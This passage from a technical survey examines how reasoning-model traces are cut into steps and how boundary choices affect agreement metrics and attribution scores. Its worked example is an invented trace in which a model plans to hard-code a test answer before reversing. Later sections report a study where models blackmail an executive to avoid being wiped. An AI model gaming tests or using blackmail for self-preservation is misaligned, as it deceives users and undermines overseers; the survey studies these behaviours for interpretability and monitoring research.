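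Lee and colleagues provide both in ReasoningFlow. Their eight labels for the model's text are planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion, and a separate label covers text from the user. There are also fourteen kinds of link:

| Purpose | Links |
|---|---|
| Deriving content | Infer; execute a plan; restate; elaborate on a fact; give an example |
| Planning | Proceed to a plan; verify; break a plan into parts; backtrack |
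| Reflecting | Positive; negative; uncertain |
| Comparing statements | Support; attack |

Only "infer" is an inference in the narrow sense. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for splitting sentences, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a piece of reasoning and a plan, because its clauses have different roles. Here is one reasonable way to apply the scheme to the example trace:

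| Unit | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test expects 17 but my function returns 15. | Restatement | Restate, from the task |
| 2. Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2. | Reasoning | Infer, from 1 |
| 3. I could fix the loop, | Planning | Proceed, from 2 |
| 4. but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, | Reasoning | Infer, from 1 |
| 5. so I'll do that. | Planning | Proceed, from 4; backtrack, from 3 |
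| 6. Wait, the user asked for a general solution. | Restatement | Restate, from the task |
| 7. Let me fix the loop instead. | Planning | Proceed, from 6; backtrack, from 5 |

The decision to cheat is now its own unit, linked to its reason and to the plan that replaces it. A reader can see that the model planned to cheat and then dropped that plan.

The example has nine links for seven units, or about 1.3 each. Lee and colleagues applied the scheme to 1,260 traces, using language models to annotate most of them, after human annotators had agreed closely on labels and links in a smaller set. Units averaged between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links for every combination of model and task, even though the average trace length ranged from 29.2 to 455.6 units. At two links per unit, a trace of 456 units has about 900 links out of more than 100,000 possible pairs. Most units therefore depend directly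 on very little of the earlier text, which makes it practical to check a step against its premises alone. The average includes every kind of link, so the number of logical premises per step is lower.

The extra labels cover a lot of what reasoning models do. In Lee and colleagues' data, the models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and a whole answer 6.1 times. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrections were right. A graph of inferences alone would contain the old and new results without showing that one replaced the other. The "assumption" label also helps with proofs by contradiction, because it marks the steps that depend on a supposition. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs, recognisable by a link from an assumption to the later step that refutes it.

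ReasoningFlow still doesn't isolate the bad step in the example's second sentence. Both clauses are reasoning, so the rule for splitting sentences keeps them in one unit, along with the move from the skipped entries to the shortfall. Splitting at "since" as well would make the move a link between two units. But ReasoningFlow's links can only connect units, not other links, so an undercut such as "the last two entries are both 0" couldn't be linked to the move. Recording the undercut would require a node for the move itself, as in the Argument Interchange Format.

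## How reliably people and programs find the boundaries

Two annotators could agree that "so I'll do that" announces a plan but disagree about whether it is a separate unit or the end of a longer one. Several papers on reasoning traces give all annotators the same ready-made units, so their agreement figures measure agreement on labels but not on boundaries. Readers could easily mistake the high "inter-annotator agreement" in these papers for evidence that people see the same steps in a trace.

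### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Suppose annotator A applies the rules for elementary discourse units to the example trace and cuts it into nine clauses. Annotator B leaves the first two sentences whole and gets seven units. A has marked eight boundaries inside the trace and B has marked six, all of which A marked too. Boundary F1 is twice the number of shared boundaries, divided by the total number that the two annotators marked:

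boundary F1 = (2 × 6) / (8 + 6) = 0.86

Exact-unit F1 does the same with whole units. Only the last five units, from "I could fix the loop" onwards, are identical in both versions:

exact-unit F1 = (2 × 5) / (9 + 7) = 0.63

Boundary F1 and exact-unit F1 differ because each boundary that B leaves out keeps two of A's units from matching exactly. Boundary F1 matters more for deciding where to stop a trace and resample it. If graders mark each unit, exact-unit F1 matters more, because graders with different units are marking different things.

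Both scores treat a near miss as a complete miss. Suppose annotator C produces nine units like A's, but puts the first cut one word later, after "but" instead of before it. C's boundary F1 is 0.88, lower than the 0.93 C would have scored by leaving that sentence whole, even though C plainly saw the same two clauses as A.

WindowDiff is more forgiving of near misses. It slides a window of k words along the text and counts the positions where the two annotators have different numbers of boundaries inside the window. For a text of N words,

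WindowDiff = (windows with different counts) / (N − k)

so 0 is a perfect score. The usual choice of k is half the average length of a unit. The example has 53 words and A's clauses average about six, so k is 3 and there are 50 windows. C's late cut now costs 0.04, while leaving the sentence whole costs 0.06. A drawback is that k depends on whose units count as the reference. A and B differ by 0.12 if A is the reference, but by 0.16 if B is.

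Boundary similarity compares two annotators' boundaries without needing a reference. It pairs up the boundaries, gives full credit for exact matches, partial credit for near misses and none for unpaired boundaries, and averages the credit. In the table below, a boundary that is one word off gets half credit.

| Compared with A's nine clauses | Boundary F1 | Exact-unit F1 | WindowDiff (0 is best) | Boundary similarity |
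|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences left whole (B) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| First sentence left whole | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| First cut one word late (C) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| A cut at every comma and full stop | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

Lenient scoring isn't always appropriate for near misses. C's late cut would make little difference to a monitor, but a researcher who resampled from it would force the model to continue after the word "but".

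The last row of the table shows a program that cuts at punctuation without using the meaning of the text. Its boundary F1 is slightly higher than that of B, a person making a reasonable choice. A raw score of 0.88 therefore means little without a simple rule's score on the same text for comparison.

Two other measures correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the form

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

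so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For labels, disagreement means choosing different categories. The version for unitizing measures how much text one annotator includes in a unit and another leaves out, and compares this with what random placement of the units would produce. It suits tasks where units have gaps between them, such as marking the arguments in an essay.

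Gamma matches one annotator's units with another's so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for a match rises with the difference in position and in label, and a unit without a partner adds a fixed penalty. Gamma then compares the total with the total for randomised annotations. It can handle overlapping units, but because it combines boundaries and labels in one number, a low score doesn't show which of the two the annotators disagreed about.

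For both measures, chance means placing units at random. But people cut near punctuation, so two annotators who share only this habit will still score well above chance. A punctuation baseline is therefore worth reporting alongside alpha or gamma.

### Clauses and argument components

How well a program predicts boundaries is indirect evidence of how consistently people place them. A program trained on some of the annotators' boundaries can predict the rest only if the annotators placed them predictably, so a very high score means that the human boundaries follow rules.

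Much of the testing uses data from DISRPT, a recurring competition in discourse analysis. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had 39 datasets in 16 languages, annotated under six frameworks. The datasets don't all use the same unit. For example, German RST annotators left relative clauses attached while English RST annotators split them off, and only some RST datasets allow a unit to be interrupted. A segmentation score therefore shows how well a program follows one set of rules.

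In October 2026, Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, tested whether generative language models can do this work. They used the Wall Street Journal articles annotated under Carlson and Marcu's rules and the GUM collection, which covers both writing and speech. For the newspaper articles, they took the 2025 competition's division into training and test sets, and they used its official scorer throughout. The scorer checks whether each word starts a new unit. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

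| Program | Newspaper articles | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, trained for the task | 98.2 | 95.7 to 95.9 |
| Specialised parser built on a much smaller model | 96.0 to 96.7 | 93.7 to 94.8 |
| Large models given only examples, with the output format enforced | 86.5 to 89.4 | 83.1 to 84.7 |
| Large model given only examples, output unrestricted | 66.3 | 60.2 |

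The 98.2 is a new record, just above an earlier 97.9. The first row gives the trained language models' results only for the better of two output formats. Most of their lead comes from boundaries that fall inside a sentence and have no punctuation before them, like the one before "but" in the example's first sentence. The models found 97.0% to 97.9% of these in the newspaper articles, while the two larger versions of the specialised parser found 92.8% to 93.4%. A segmenter can't find these boundaries by following punctuation alone, so a separate score for them is more informative than the overall F1.

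These results suggest that people can mark clauses very consistently once they have a detailed manual. But some of the test annotations are publicly available, and Gessler and Zeldes didn't check whether the models had seen them in training. Other languages had much less training data, and their best scores were lower, at 91.4 for Chinese, 92.7 for Basque, 94.2 for Persian and 95.9 for German.

One of the trained models found speech only slightly harder to segment than writing, scoring 95.4 on GUM's spoken texts and 96.2 on its written ones. This is encouraging for traces, which ReasoningFlow compares to improvised speech, although traces can contain columns of equations, which are rare in speech. Both scores are well above the 82.3 of the segmenter that Chen, Liu and colleagues ran on traces, so anyone repeating that study could now use a better one.

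Argument components, the spans of text that serve as claims or premises, are much harder to identify because an annotator has to decide whether a passage argues for anything before deciding where it starts and ends. In the example trace, the annotator would have to decide whether "The test expects 17" is a premise of an argument about the sum or just a report of what the model has seen, a choice that dividing the text by clause doesn't require.

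*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a collection of argumentation tasks, including dividing web texts into argumentative and non-argumentative spans. A span counted as correct only if it exactly matched a human annotator's span. The best model trained on this dataset had an F1 of 0.270, and the best model trained only on other argumentation tasks scored 0.207. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without fine-tuning. Today's best models are well ahead of all of these and may score higher.

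The exact-match rule is stricter than the DISRPT scorer, which checks only where units begin, but this can't explain the whole gap. If a program got each end of a unit right 98% of the time, and its errors at the two ends were independent, it would get both ends right 96% of the time. Under the same assumption, a program that got both right only 27% of the time would get each end right about 52% of the time. The low scores could come from weak models, inconsistent human annotation or both, and these experiments can't separate the two. Either way, anyone cutting traces into argument components can't assume that the boundaries will be as reliable as those of clauses.

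### Agreement on labels in traces

The best-known agreement figures for traces come from ReasoningFlow, a scheme that labels the parts of a trace and links each one to earlier parts. Four of its developers annotated 31 traces, with two working independently on each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for labels and 0.919 for links, and researchers commonly treat anything above 0.8 as highly reliable. But Lee and colleagues gave every annotator the same segmentation, which one of the developers had made by hand. The figures therefore show that people can consistently label and link a shared set of units, but not whether a second person would have divided the traces into the same units.

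Some disagreements about labels may be disagreements about boundaries. In one geometry trace, a single sentence contains both the fact that Z is a midpoint and a plan to use the midpoint formula to locate X. One annotator labelled the sentence as reasoning and another labelled it as planning, and each label fits part of it. If the annotators had been able to split the sentence, they might have agreed on both halves, or one might have split it while the other left it whole. When the segmentation is fixed, the problem can only appear as a disagreement about the label.

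Lee and colleagues also gave language models the human boundaries when testing them on the same traces. The best F1 was 0.865 for labels and 0.646 for links. In a later check, one person corrected the models' annotations of 30 traces. Measured against the corrected versions, the original annotations scored 0.909 for labels and 0.869 for links. These scores are higher partly because a reviewer who edits existing annotations tends to leave debatable choices alone. The reviewer also had instructions not to change the segmentation.

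Lee and colleagues compared a model's cuts with the human ones. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one side divided a sentence or part of a sentence that the other left whole. The model made the finer cut in 64.2% of these cases. These percentages don't show how common mismatches were. The researchers judged from the resulting graphs that the different cuts had little effect on the overall structure.

Gessler and Zeldes measured this effect in ordinary discourse parsing. When they replaced human boundaries with predicted ones, the score of one large model's finished trees fell from 57.2 to 55.1 on newspaper articles and from 48.0 to 43.9 on GUM. These losses are modest, but almost all of this model's boundaries were correct. A segmenter that made more mistakes on traces would presumably lower the score further.

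Other studies of traces have also measured agreement on how to label units that were already fixed. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) cut competition mathematics traces at words such as "Wait" and "However", and at paragraph breaks that marked a coherent change in the reasoning. They then sorted 4,355 steps into informative, irrelevant and repetitive ones. Three graduate students checked the labels on a random subset, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. Two people could easily disagree, however, about which paragraph breaks mark a coherent change.

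The labels also depend on where the trace is divided into steps. Nearly half of the steps were labelled repetitive because a later step made the same point more completely. If one of these steps had been joined to a neighbour that added something new, the combined step would probably have been labelled informative.

### Checking a parser against a model

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested their parser, which starts a new step at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Wait", and merges any piece shorter than 100 characters into the next one. They ran it on 545 traces in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered graduate-level science questions, and compared its boundaries with those GPT-5 Mini chose in the same traces.

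The parser produced 62.1 steps per trace on average, and 91.5% of them matched GPT-5 Mini's. Another 8.4% were too large, because the parser had not split text that GPT-5 Mini split. Fewer than 0.1% were too small. Errors were unevenly spread, with more than 10% of the steps wrong in about one trace in eight.

The 91.5% match is weaker evidence than a match with an independent reference would be. The researchers chose the parser's marker words partly by having GPT-5 Mini extract keywords from a sample of traces, so the comparison partly measures how well the model agrees with itself. It also doesn't show whether people would cut the traces in the same places. The list of markers is different for each model, and the researchers didn't test the parser on coding tasks.

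The rule for short pieces explains why nearly all the errors are in one direction. It also affects the example trace. The parser ignores case, so it would cut before "so I'll do that", then merge that piece with the sentence that begins with "Wait" because it has only 16 characters. The decision to cheat would then be in the same step as the reason for dropping it, and a monitor that gave each step a single verdict might well pass that step.

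Banfi and colleagues first tried to divide traces by meaning. They turned sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, and tried several ways of grouping neighbouring sentences. None produced boundaries stable enough to use. The groups often reflected sentence length and recurring words like "so" more than the content of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that there is no single correct way to divide a trace, because neighbouring sentences could be separate steps or fragments of one calculation.

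### One rule, different models

A program that cuts at blank lines makes the same cuts every time, but its units aren't necessarily comparable across models. Cochran (2026) discovered this by accident in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a preregistered reproduction, meaning that Cochran published the analysis plan before running the study. In the method under test, software stops an answer at each step boundary, samples five short continuations, and measures how much their answers vary. If the variation never rises from one step to the next, the final answer is more likely to be correct.

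Following the plan, Cochran cut answers at blank lines and excluded any with fewer than two usable steps. The answers came from four open models on 1,319 school mathematics problems and 500 harder competition problems. The rule excluded none of the answers from the one reasoning model and between 0.2% and 1.7% of those from Qwen and Llama. It excluded 8.6% of Mistral's answers to the competition problems and 14.0% of its answers to the school problems.

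The instructions largely caused this. They required each model to put every step on its own line, but the program split answers only at blank lines. Mistral often followed the instructions exactly, so the program counted its whole answer as one step. Cochran examined 100 of Mistral's answers to the school problems. The rule had excluded 14 of them, and all 14 had at least two steps when split at single line breaks.

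Even the remaining answers had coarser units than intended. Splitting at blank lines gave a median of 2 units for Mistral and 7 for Qwen, while splitting at single line breaks gave 8 and 25. Long answers had too many units for the program, which allowed at most eight. About half of Qwen's answers to the competition problems reached that limit, and in those that exceeded it, the last unit contained all the rest of the text.

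Differences like these can be mistaken for differences between models. On the school problems, the variation never rose in 69.3% of Mistral's answers and 56.3% of Qwen's. But the typical Mistral answer had only three measurements, while the typical Qwen answer had five. If each step independently had an 85% chance of not raising the variation, it would never rise in 72% of answers with three measurements and 52% of answers with five. The number of units alone could therefore produce a gap of this size. Cochran warns against comparing these shares between models for this reason, but considers the comparison of accuracy within each model sound.

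The study Cochran was reproducing instead looked for explicit labels such as "Step 1:", used blank lines or sentences where it found none, and reported no exclusions. This fallback can produce different kinds of units for models that write labels and models that don't. Researchers can catch problems like Mistral's early by reporting each model's median number of units and the share of its traces that the rule doesn't split.

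### When a language model makes the cuts

Layout matters less if a language model reads the trace and decides where the steps are. The obvious method is to ask the model to copy out the trace with markers between the steps, but it can change the text as it copies. The model generates the copy like any other text, so where the original has a typing error or an odd mathematical symbol, it may assign a higher probability to a corrected version. Even if a model copied each token correctly 99.99% of the time, independently, about a third of its copies of a 4,208-token trace would contain a change.

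When Lee and colleagues asked models to split whole traces into units, the units often didn't match the original text exactly. Many of the differences were in spaces and mathematical symbols. Some units were also more than 10,000 characters long.

Wang and colleagues also gave cuts that change from one run to the next as a reason to avoid model segmenters. This variation comes from sampling. If a model gives a 60% probability to a cut before "so I'll do that", two runs will make the same choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Later cuts can also depend on earlier ones, because the markers already written are part of the model's input and it may continue in the same style. Always taking the most probable token should remove most of this variation, but every run would then make a cut to which the model gave only a 60% probability. Researchers could measure the instability by running a segmenter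 twice and treating the two results as two annotators.

Changes the model makes to the text while segmenting it are easier to deal with. One solution is an exact-partition rule, which accepts a segmentation only if the units, joined in order, reproduce the original character for character. A program can check this and ask the model to try again if it fails. Lee and colleagues repaired the mismatches instead. They first cut each trace into large chunks at certain paragraph breaks to keep the model's task short, and the model then divided the chunks. Where its units differed from the original, a program found the alignment that preserved the most shared text.

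A safer solution is to make changes to the source text impossible. The trained models in Gessler and Zeldes's study can only mark the structure or issue a command that copies the next token from the source. The benefit of restricting the output also shows in the results for models that had only examples to work from. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large model with unrestricted output, failed to produce a usable analysis for 9 of the 38 newspaper articles. Each failure counted as zero, which probably explains much of its low score.

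*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to traces. A program first splits the trace at line breaks and sentence-ending punctuation. The language model then reads the fragments in order and decides, at each gap, whether a new step starts there. It writes only one token per decision, and the program supplies the rest of the text. The model can therefore use the context to keep a calculation in one step, but it cannot edit the text.

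This method can join fragments but can't divide them. In the example, the third sentence is a single fragment, so the plan to cheat would stay in the same unit as the observation before it. Starting from clauses would fix that, but the method couldn't recover any boundary that the clause segmenter missed. The model could also decide after every word whether to cut, which would take 52 decisions for the example and thousands for a real trace.

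None of these fixes shows that the cuts are in the right places. An exact-partition rule accepts a segmentation that splits every word, as long as no characters are missing.

### Which units have a boundary score on traces

None of these trace studies reports having two people independently divide the same trace into units. The only boundary score for traces is for the steps that Banfi and colleagues cut at transition words, and it compares those cuts with a language model's. Clause boundaries have excellent scores on newspaper articles and good scores on speech, but none on traces. ReasoningFlow reports agreement on the labels of its units and the links between them, but not on their boundaries. The boundaries of argument components are unreliable even in web texts.

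With blank-line and sentence rules, a program makes every cut, so annotators have no chance to disagree about the boundaries. These studies also don't measure whether people would choose the same boundaries as the program.

Claims and inferential moves need different tests of agreement. Extracted claims have no boundaries to compare, so an evaluator has to judge which claims in two lists mean the same thing despite different wording, then count the matches. If the lists differ in length, as the annotators' and ChatGPT's sometimes did in *Factcheck-Bench*, they can't fully match. For a move, annotators would have to agree on the premises as well as the conclusion. One might trace "the sum is short by 2" to the skipped entries and another to the difference between 17 and 15, even if both had divided the text in the same places.

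## How the choice of unit changes attribution scores

Cutting a trace in different places can change how much influence an attribution method assigns to each part, even if the model and the text stay the same. The size of the change depends on the method, because only some methods give a merged unit the sum of its parts' scores.

### Forced answers and resampling

Bogdan and colleagues looked for sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, since no sentence can change the result of a problem the model always solves. They kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

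The simplest method they tried is forced answering. It stops the trace after a sentence, adds words that introduce a final answer, and records the answer the model gives. Repeating this 100 times gives a distribution of answers at that point. The score of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution before it and the distribution after it:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

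where the sum runs over every possible answer a. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it rises as they move apart.

Sentences that carry out calculations scored highest under forced answering, but Bogdan and colleagues object that the method can credit the wrong sentence. If an early plan makes a calculation inevitable, forced answers will still be wrong until the calculation appears, so the method will credit only the calculation.

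Counterfactual importance avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence Sᵢ, it works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
2. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and sample another 100.
3. From the first set, discard continuations in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. A program judges this by comparing the sentences' embeddings.
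4. Compare the final answers.

importance(Sᵢ) = D(answers when Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ ‖ answers after Sᵢ)

By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. One trace shows why the two methods disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, overlooking the leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer falls between sentences 6 and 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model suggests converting the number to decimal. Forced answering misses the jump because the model has proposed the conversion but not yet done it. Treating sentences 6 to 13 as a single unit would also hide much of the jump, because the earlier fall would partly cancel it.

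### Attention suppression

A Transformer draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. To measure how one sentence directly affects another, Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to the first sentence and run the model over the rest of its original trace. They then measure how much its predictions change at each token of the later sentence:

effect(Sᵢ → Sⱼ) = average, over the tokens of Sⱼ, of log D(predictions with and without attention to Sᵢ)

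They compared this with a version of resampling that also works on pairs. It takes the probability that a sentence like Sⱼ appears later when the trace keeps Sᵢ, and subtracts the probability when a different sentence replaces Sᵢ. In a problem about counting digits, for example, the probability that a later sentence would begin counting the 4s in the units place was 0.39 higher when the trace kept the sentence that planned this count.

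The resampling and suppression scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers also scored sentences by how much attention they received from "receiver heads", parts of the model that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the resampling scores and 0.19 with the suppression scores.

Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations of 0.20 and 0.34 substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that suppression is meant to exclude. Even so, two methods with a correlation of 0.2 could still often pick different sentences from the same trace. Larger units might improve agreement by averaging out noise, or worsen it by mixing sentences with different effects.

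### Advantage

KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and it also counts shifts among answers that nobody is asking about. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise both objections and propose a signed measure from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches a chosen outcome when it continues from the text s. The advantage of a step a is

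A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

The outcome can be a correct answer or the original trace's answer. Du and colleagues cut traces at blank lines, sample 50 continuations at each cut, and call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1.

Advantage compares a step with what the model would probably have done anyway. A step can therefore be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, if the model reliably works out the same thing whenever it continues from the point just before that step. In the example trace, if the model almost always wrote "so I'll do that" after noticing that hard-coding would pass the test, the decision to cheat would score close to zero and the observation would get the credit.

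Suppose resampling the example gave the following probabilities of ending with hard-coded 17. The numbers are invented, and the first two sentences stay whole to keep the table short.

| Text added | Probability afterwards | Advantage of this piece | Advantage of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start of trace) | 0.10 | | |
| The test expects 17 but my function returns 15. | 0.12 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
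| Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2. | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| I could fix the loop, | 0.05 | −0.05 | |
| but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, | 0.55 | +0.50 | |
| so I'll do that. | 0.90 | +0.35 | +0.80 |
| Wait, the user asked for a general solution. | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Let me fix the loop instead. | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

With a cut-off of 0.1, three of the smaller pieces and two of the sentences are consequential. The paragraph as a whole is not, because its advantage is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. A researcher who scored only whole paragraphs would conclude that nothing in this one affected the decision to cheat.

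### Merging and splitting

Advantages add up because the text after one step is the text before the next. If V₀ is the probability at the start and Vₙ the probability after n steps, then

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

Every value in the middle cancels. Splitting a paragraph therefore divides its advantage among the parts without changing the total.

The number of units that score above a threshold can change with the choice of unit. If five clauses each raise the probability by 0.06, all fall below a cut-off of 0.1, but the paragraph that contains them scores 0.30. The opposite happens when effects cancel. If one sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the next returns it to 0.5, both sentences have large effects, but the paragraph scores zero. A statement such as "2% of steps are consequential" therefore means little unless the reader knows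 what counts as a step.

Small effects are also harder to detect. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two sets of 50 continuations can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near 0.5, and that detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations at each cut. Because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting the paragraph's effect of 0.30 would take about 44 continuations at each of two cuts, or 88 in total. Detecting the clauses' effects of 0.06 would take about 1,090 at each of six cuts, or 6,540 in total.

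To get by with 50 continuations, Du and colleagues pool results from neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and a program finds the jumps. A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that its jump exceeds 0.1, and if the program can place the jump at exactly that step. Because the program counts in steps, its results depend on the unit in several ways:

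- **Gradual climbs.** In simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps, the program labelled a step as consequential in 81% of cases, although no single step was responsible. The five clauses above might therefore get no label or a misleading one. Du and colleagues estimate that steady climbs affect at most 13% of their real data, but they would probably be more common with clauses, because one jump could spread over several of them.
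- **Short-lived changes.** The program never labels a rise that disappears after one step. Suppose one paragraph raises the probability to 0.9 and the last clause of the next returns it to 0.5. Measured by paragraph, the higher level appears only once and the program ignores it. If the second paragraph is cut into four clauses, the higher level appears four times. In simulations, the program labelled both ends of changes that lasted three to five steps about 99% of the time.
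- **Uncertain positions.** About a quarter of the jumps that were large enough failed because the program couldn't tell which of several neighbouring steps caused them. Merging those neighbours would allow many of these jumps to count.

KL divergence doesn't add up even before anyone applies a threshold. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes only two possible answers:

| Change in probability | Sum of the parts' scores | Score of the whole |
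|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 in five equal steps | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 to 0.9, then back to 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 |

For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Splitting a steady climb into five equal parts therefore gives each part about a twenty-fifth of the original score, for a total of about a fifth. KL divergence gives higher scores to large units when a trace moves steadily in one direction and to small units when it goes back and forth.

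Counterfactual importance also depends on a similarity cut-off, because it discards replacements that resemble the original. Bogdan and colleagues set the cut-off at the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different. If someone repeated the study with clauses and again used the median, about half of the replacement clauses would also count as different, even if clauses were much more predictable than sentences.

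With the same cut-off, predictable units would leave too little data. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements, and found that calculations have few alternatives. Clauses in the middle of a sentence probably have even fewer, since grammar restricts what can follow. If only 5 of 100 replacements differ, it takes about 2,000 continuations to get 100 usable ones.

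### Removing units

Resampling is expensive, so some researchers remove units from the finished trace and see how well the model still predicts the rest. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a method of this kind called AttriCoT:

1. Divide the prompt, the trace and the final answer into units.
2. Remove one unit and run the model once over the remaining text, without generating anything new.
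3. For every later unit, record the average log probability of its tokens.
4. Repeat for each unit, then fit a linear model to the results.

If Lₜ is the average log probability of unit t, the model is

Lₜ = cₜ + Σ bᵤₜ xᵤ + error

where the sum runs over all units u before t, and xᵤ is 1 if unit u is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient bᵤₜ is the influence of u on t. When every test removes a single unit, bᵤₜ is simply the fall in Lₜ when u is missing.

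Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those ranked most influential, and measuring how much the log probability of the later unit fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's rankings did better than attention suppression on all four models, by 3% to 19%. AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because it also ranks units by how removing them affects log probability.

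Averaging over tokens dilutes effects on long units. Suppose removing a premise lowers the log probability of each token in a five-token clause by 2 and changes nothing else. The premise's influence is then 2 on the clause, 0.33 (10/30) on a 30-token sentence containing the clause, and 0.07 (10/150) on a 150-token paragraph containing it. Summing would give 10 in each case, but would generally favour long units because they have more tokens to affect.

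Attention suppression also averages over tokens, and taking logarithms first dilutes the score further. If the divergence is 1 at five tokens and 0.0001 at another five, the ordinary average is about 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01. Wei and colleagues found that the published code for attention suppression omits the logarithm, and that this version worked better.

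Removing one unit at a time also misses the effect of content that appears twice. Suppose the example trace repeated, just before the third sentence, that the test expects 17. Removing either statement would hardly affect the clause about hard-coding 17, because the other would still supply the number. Each would score near zero even if removing both made the clause very unlikely. Removing a whole paragraph that contained both statements would reveal the effect.

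A second version of AttriCoT also removes randomly chosen pairs. For 100 units there are 4,950 possible pairs and the method tests 100, so it has about a 2% chance of testing any particular pair. A linear model has no term for the combined effect of two units. The extra tests improved the results only slightly, from 231.0 to 232.4 on one model.

Removal can leave a text that the model would never have written, as in the example where "instead" has no earlier plan to refer to. Macar and colleagues found that tests using artificial edits can underestimate the influence of a trace. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces that were heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other traces had effects close to zero. When the model generated a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effects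 were much larger, and some sentences eliminated the behaviour. This is another difficulty for extracted claims, because putting a rewritten claim back into a trace would be an artificial edit.

### Following content that comes back

Resampling has a similar problem with repetition. If a researcher resamples the example from the beginning, the model may start with the loop and mention two sentences later that the test expects 17. The final results will then change little, and the original first sentence will seem unimportant even though its content was only delayed.

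Macar and colleagues respond by following the content wherever it recurs. After resampling from a sentence's position, a program searches the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the program moves to that point and resamples from there, and it repeats this until no close match appears. The number of rounds that the content survives is its resilience. The revised importance score uses only continuations in which the content never returns:

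importance++(Sᵢ) = D(answers when nothing from position i onwards resembles Sᵢ ‖ answers after Sᵢ)

They applied both scores to a test in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive will wipe the model at 5pm and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence.

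With the original score, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With the revised score, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points between two equally likely outcomes. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations and don't drive the blackmail, but they describe this as a null finding, not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

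The high score for planning may partly reflect how the revised measure selects continuations. A trace that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so removing every mention of the plan comes close to removing the outcome. The same bias would tend to raise the score for self-preservation, which makes its low score more convincing.

The rules for labelling sentences also make the low score for self-preservation more convincing. A sentence that both states a plan and emphasizes survival is labelled self-preservation, so the category includes some plans, which should have raised its score. Splitting these sentences into clauses would allow a cleaner comparison between planning and self-preservation.

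However, the method removes content only from the trace. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A concern for survival could therefore affect the decision through the prompt even if it never appeared in the trace. The low score shows that writing the concern down made little difference, but the concern itself may still have mattered.

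Content can also serve as a unit across many traces. In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the probability of an interview:

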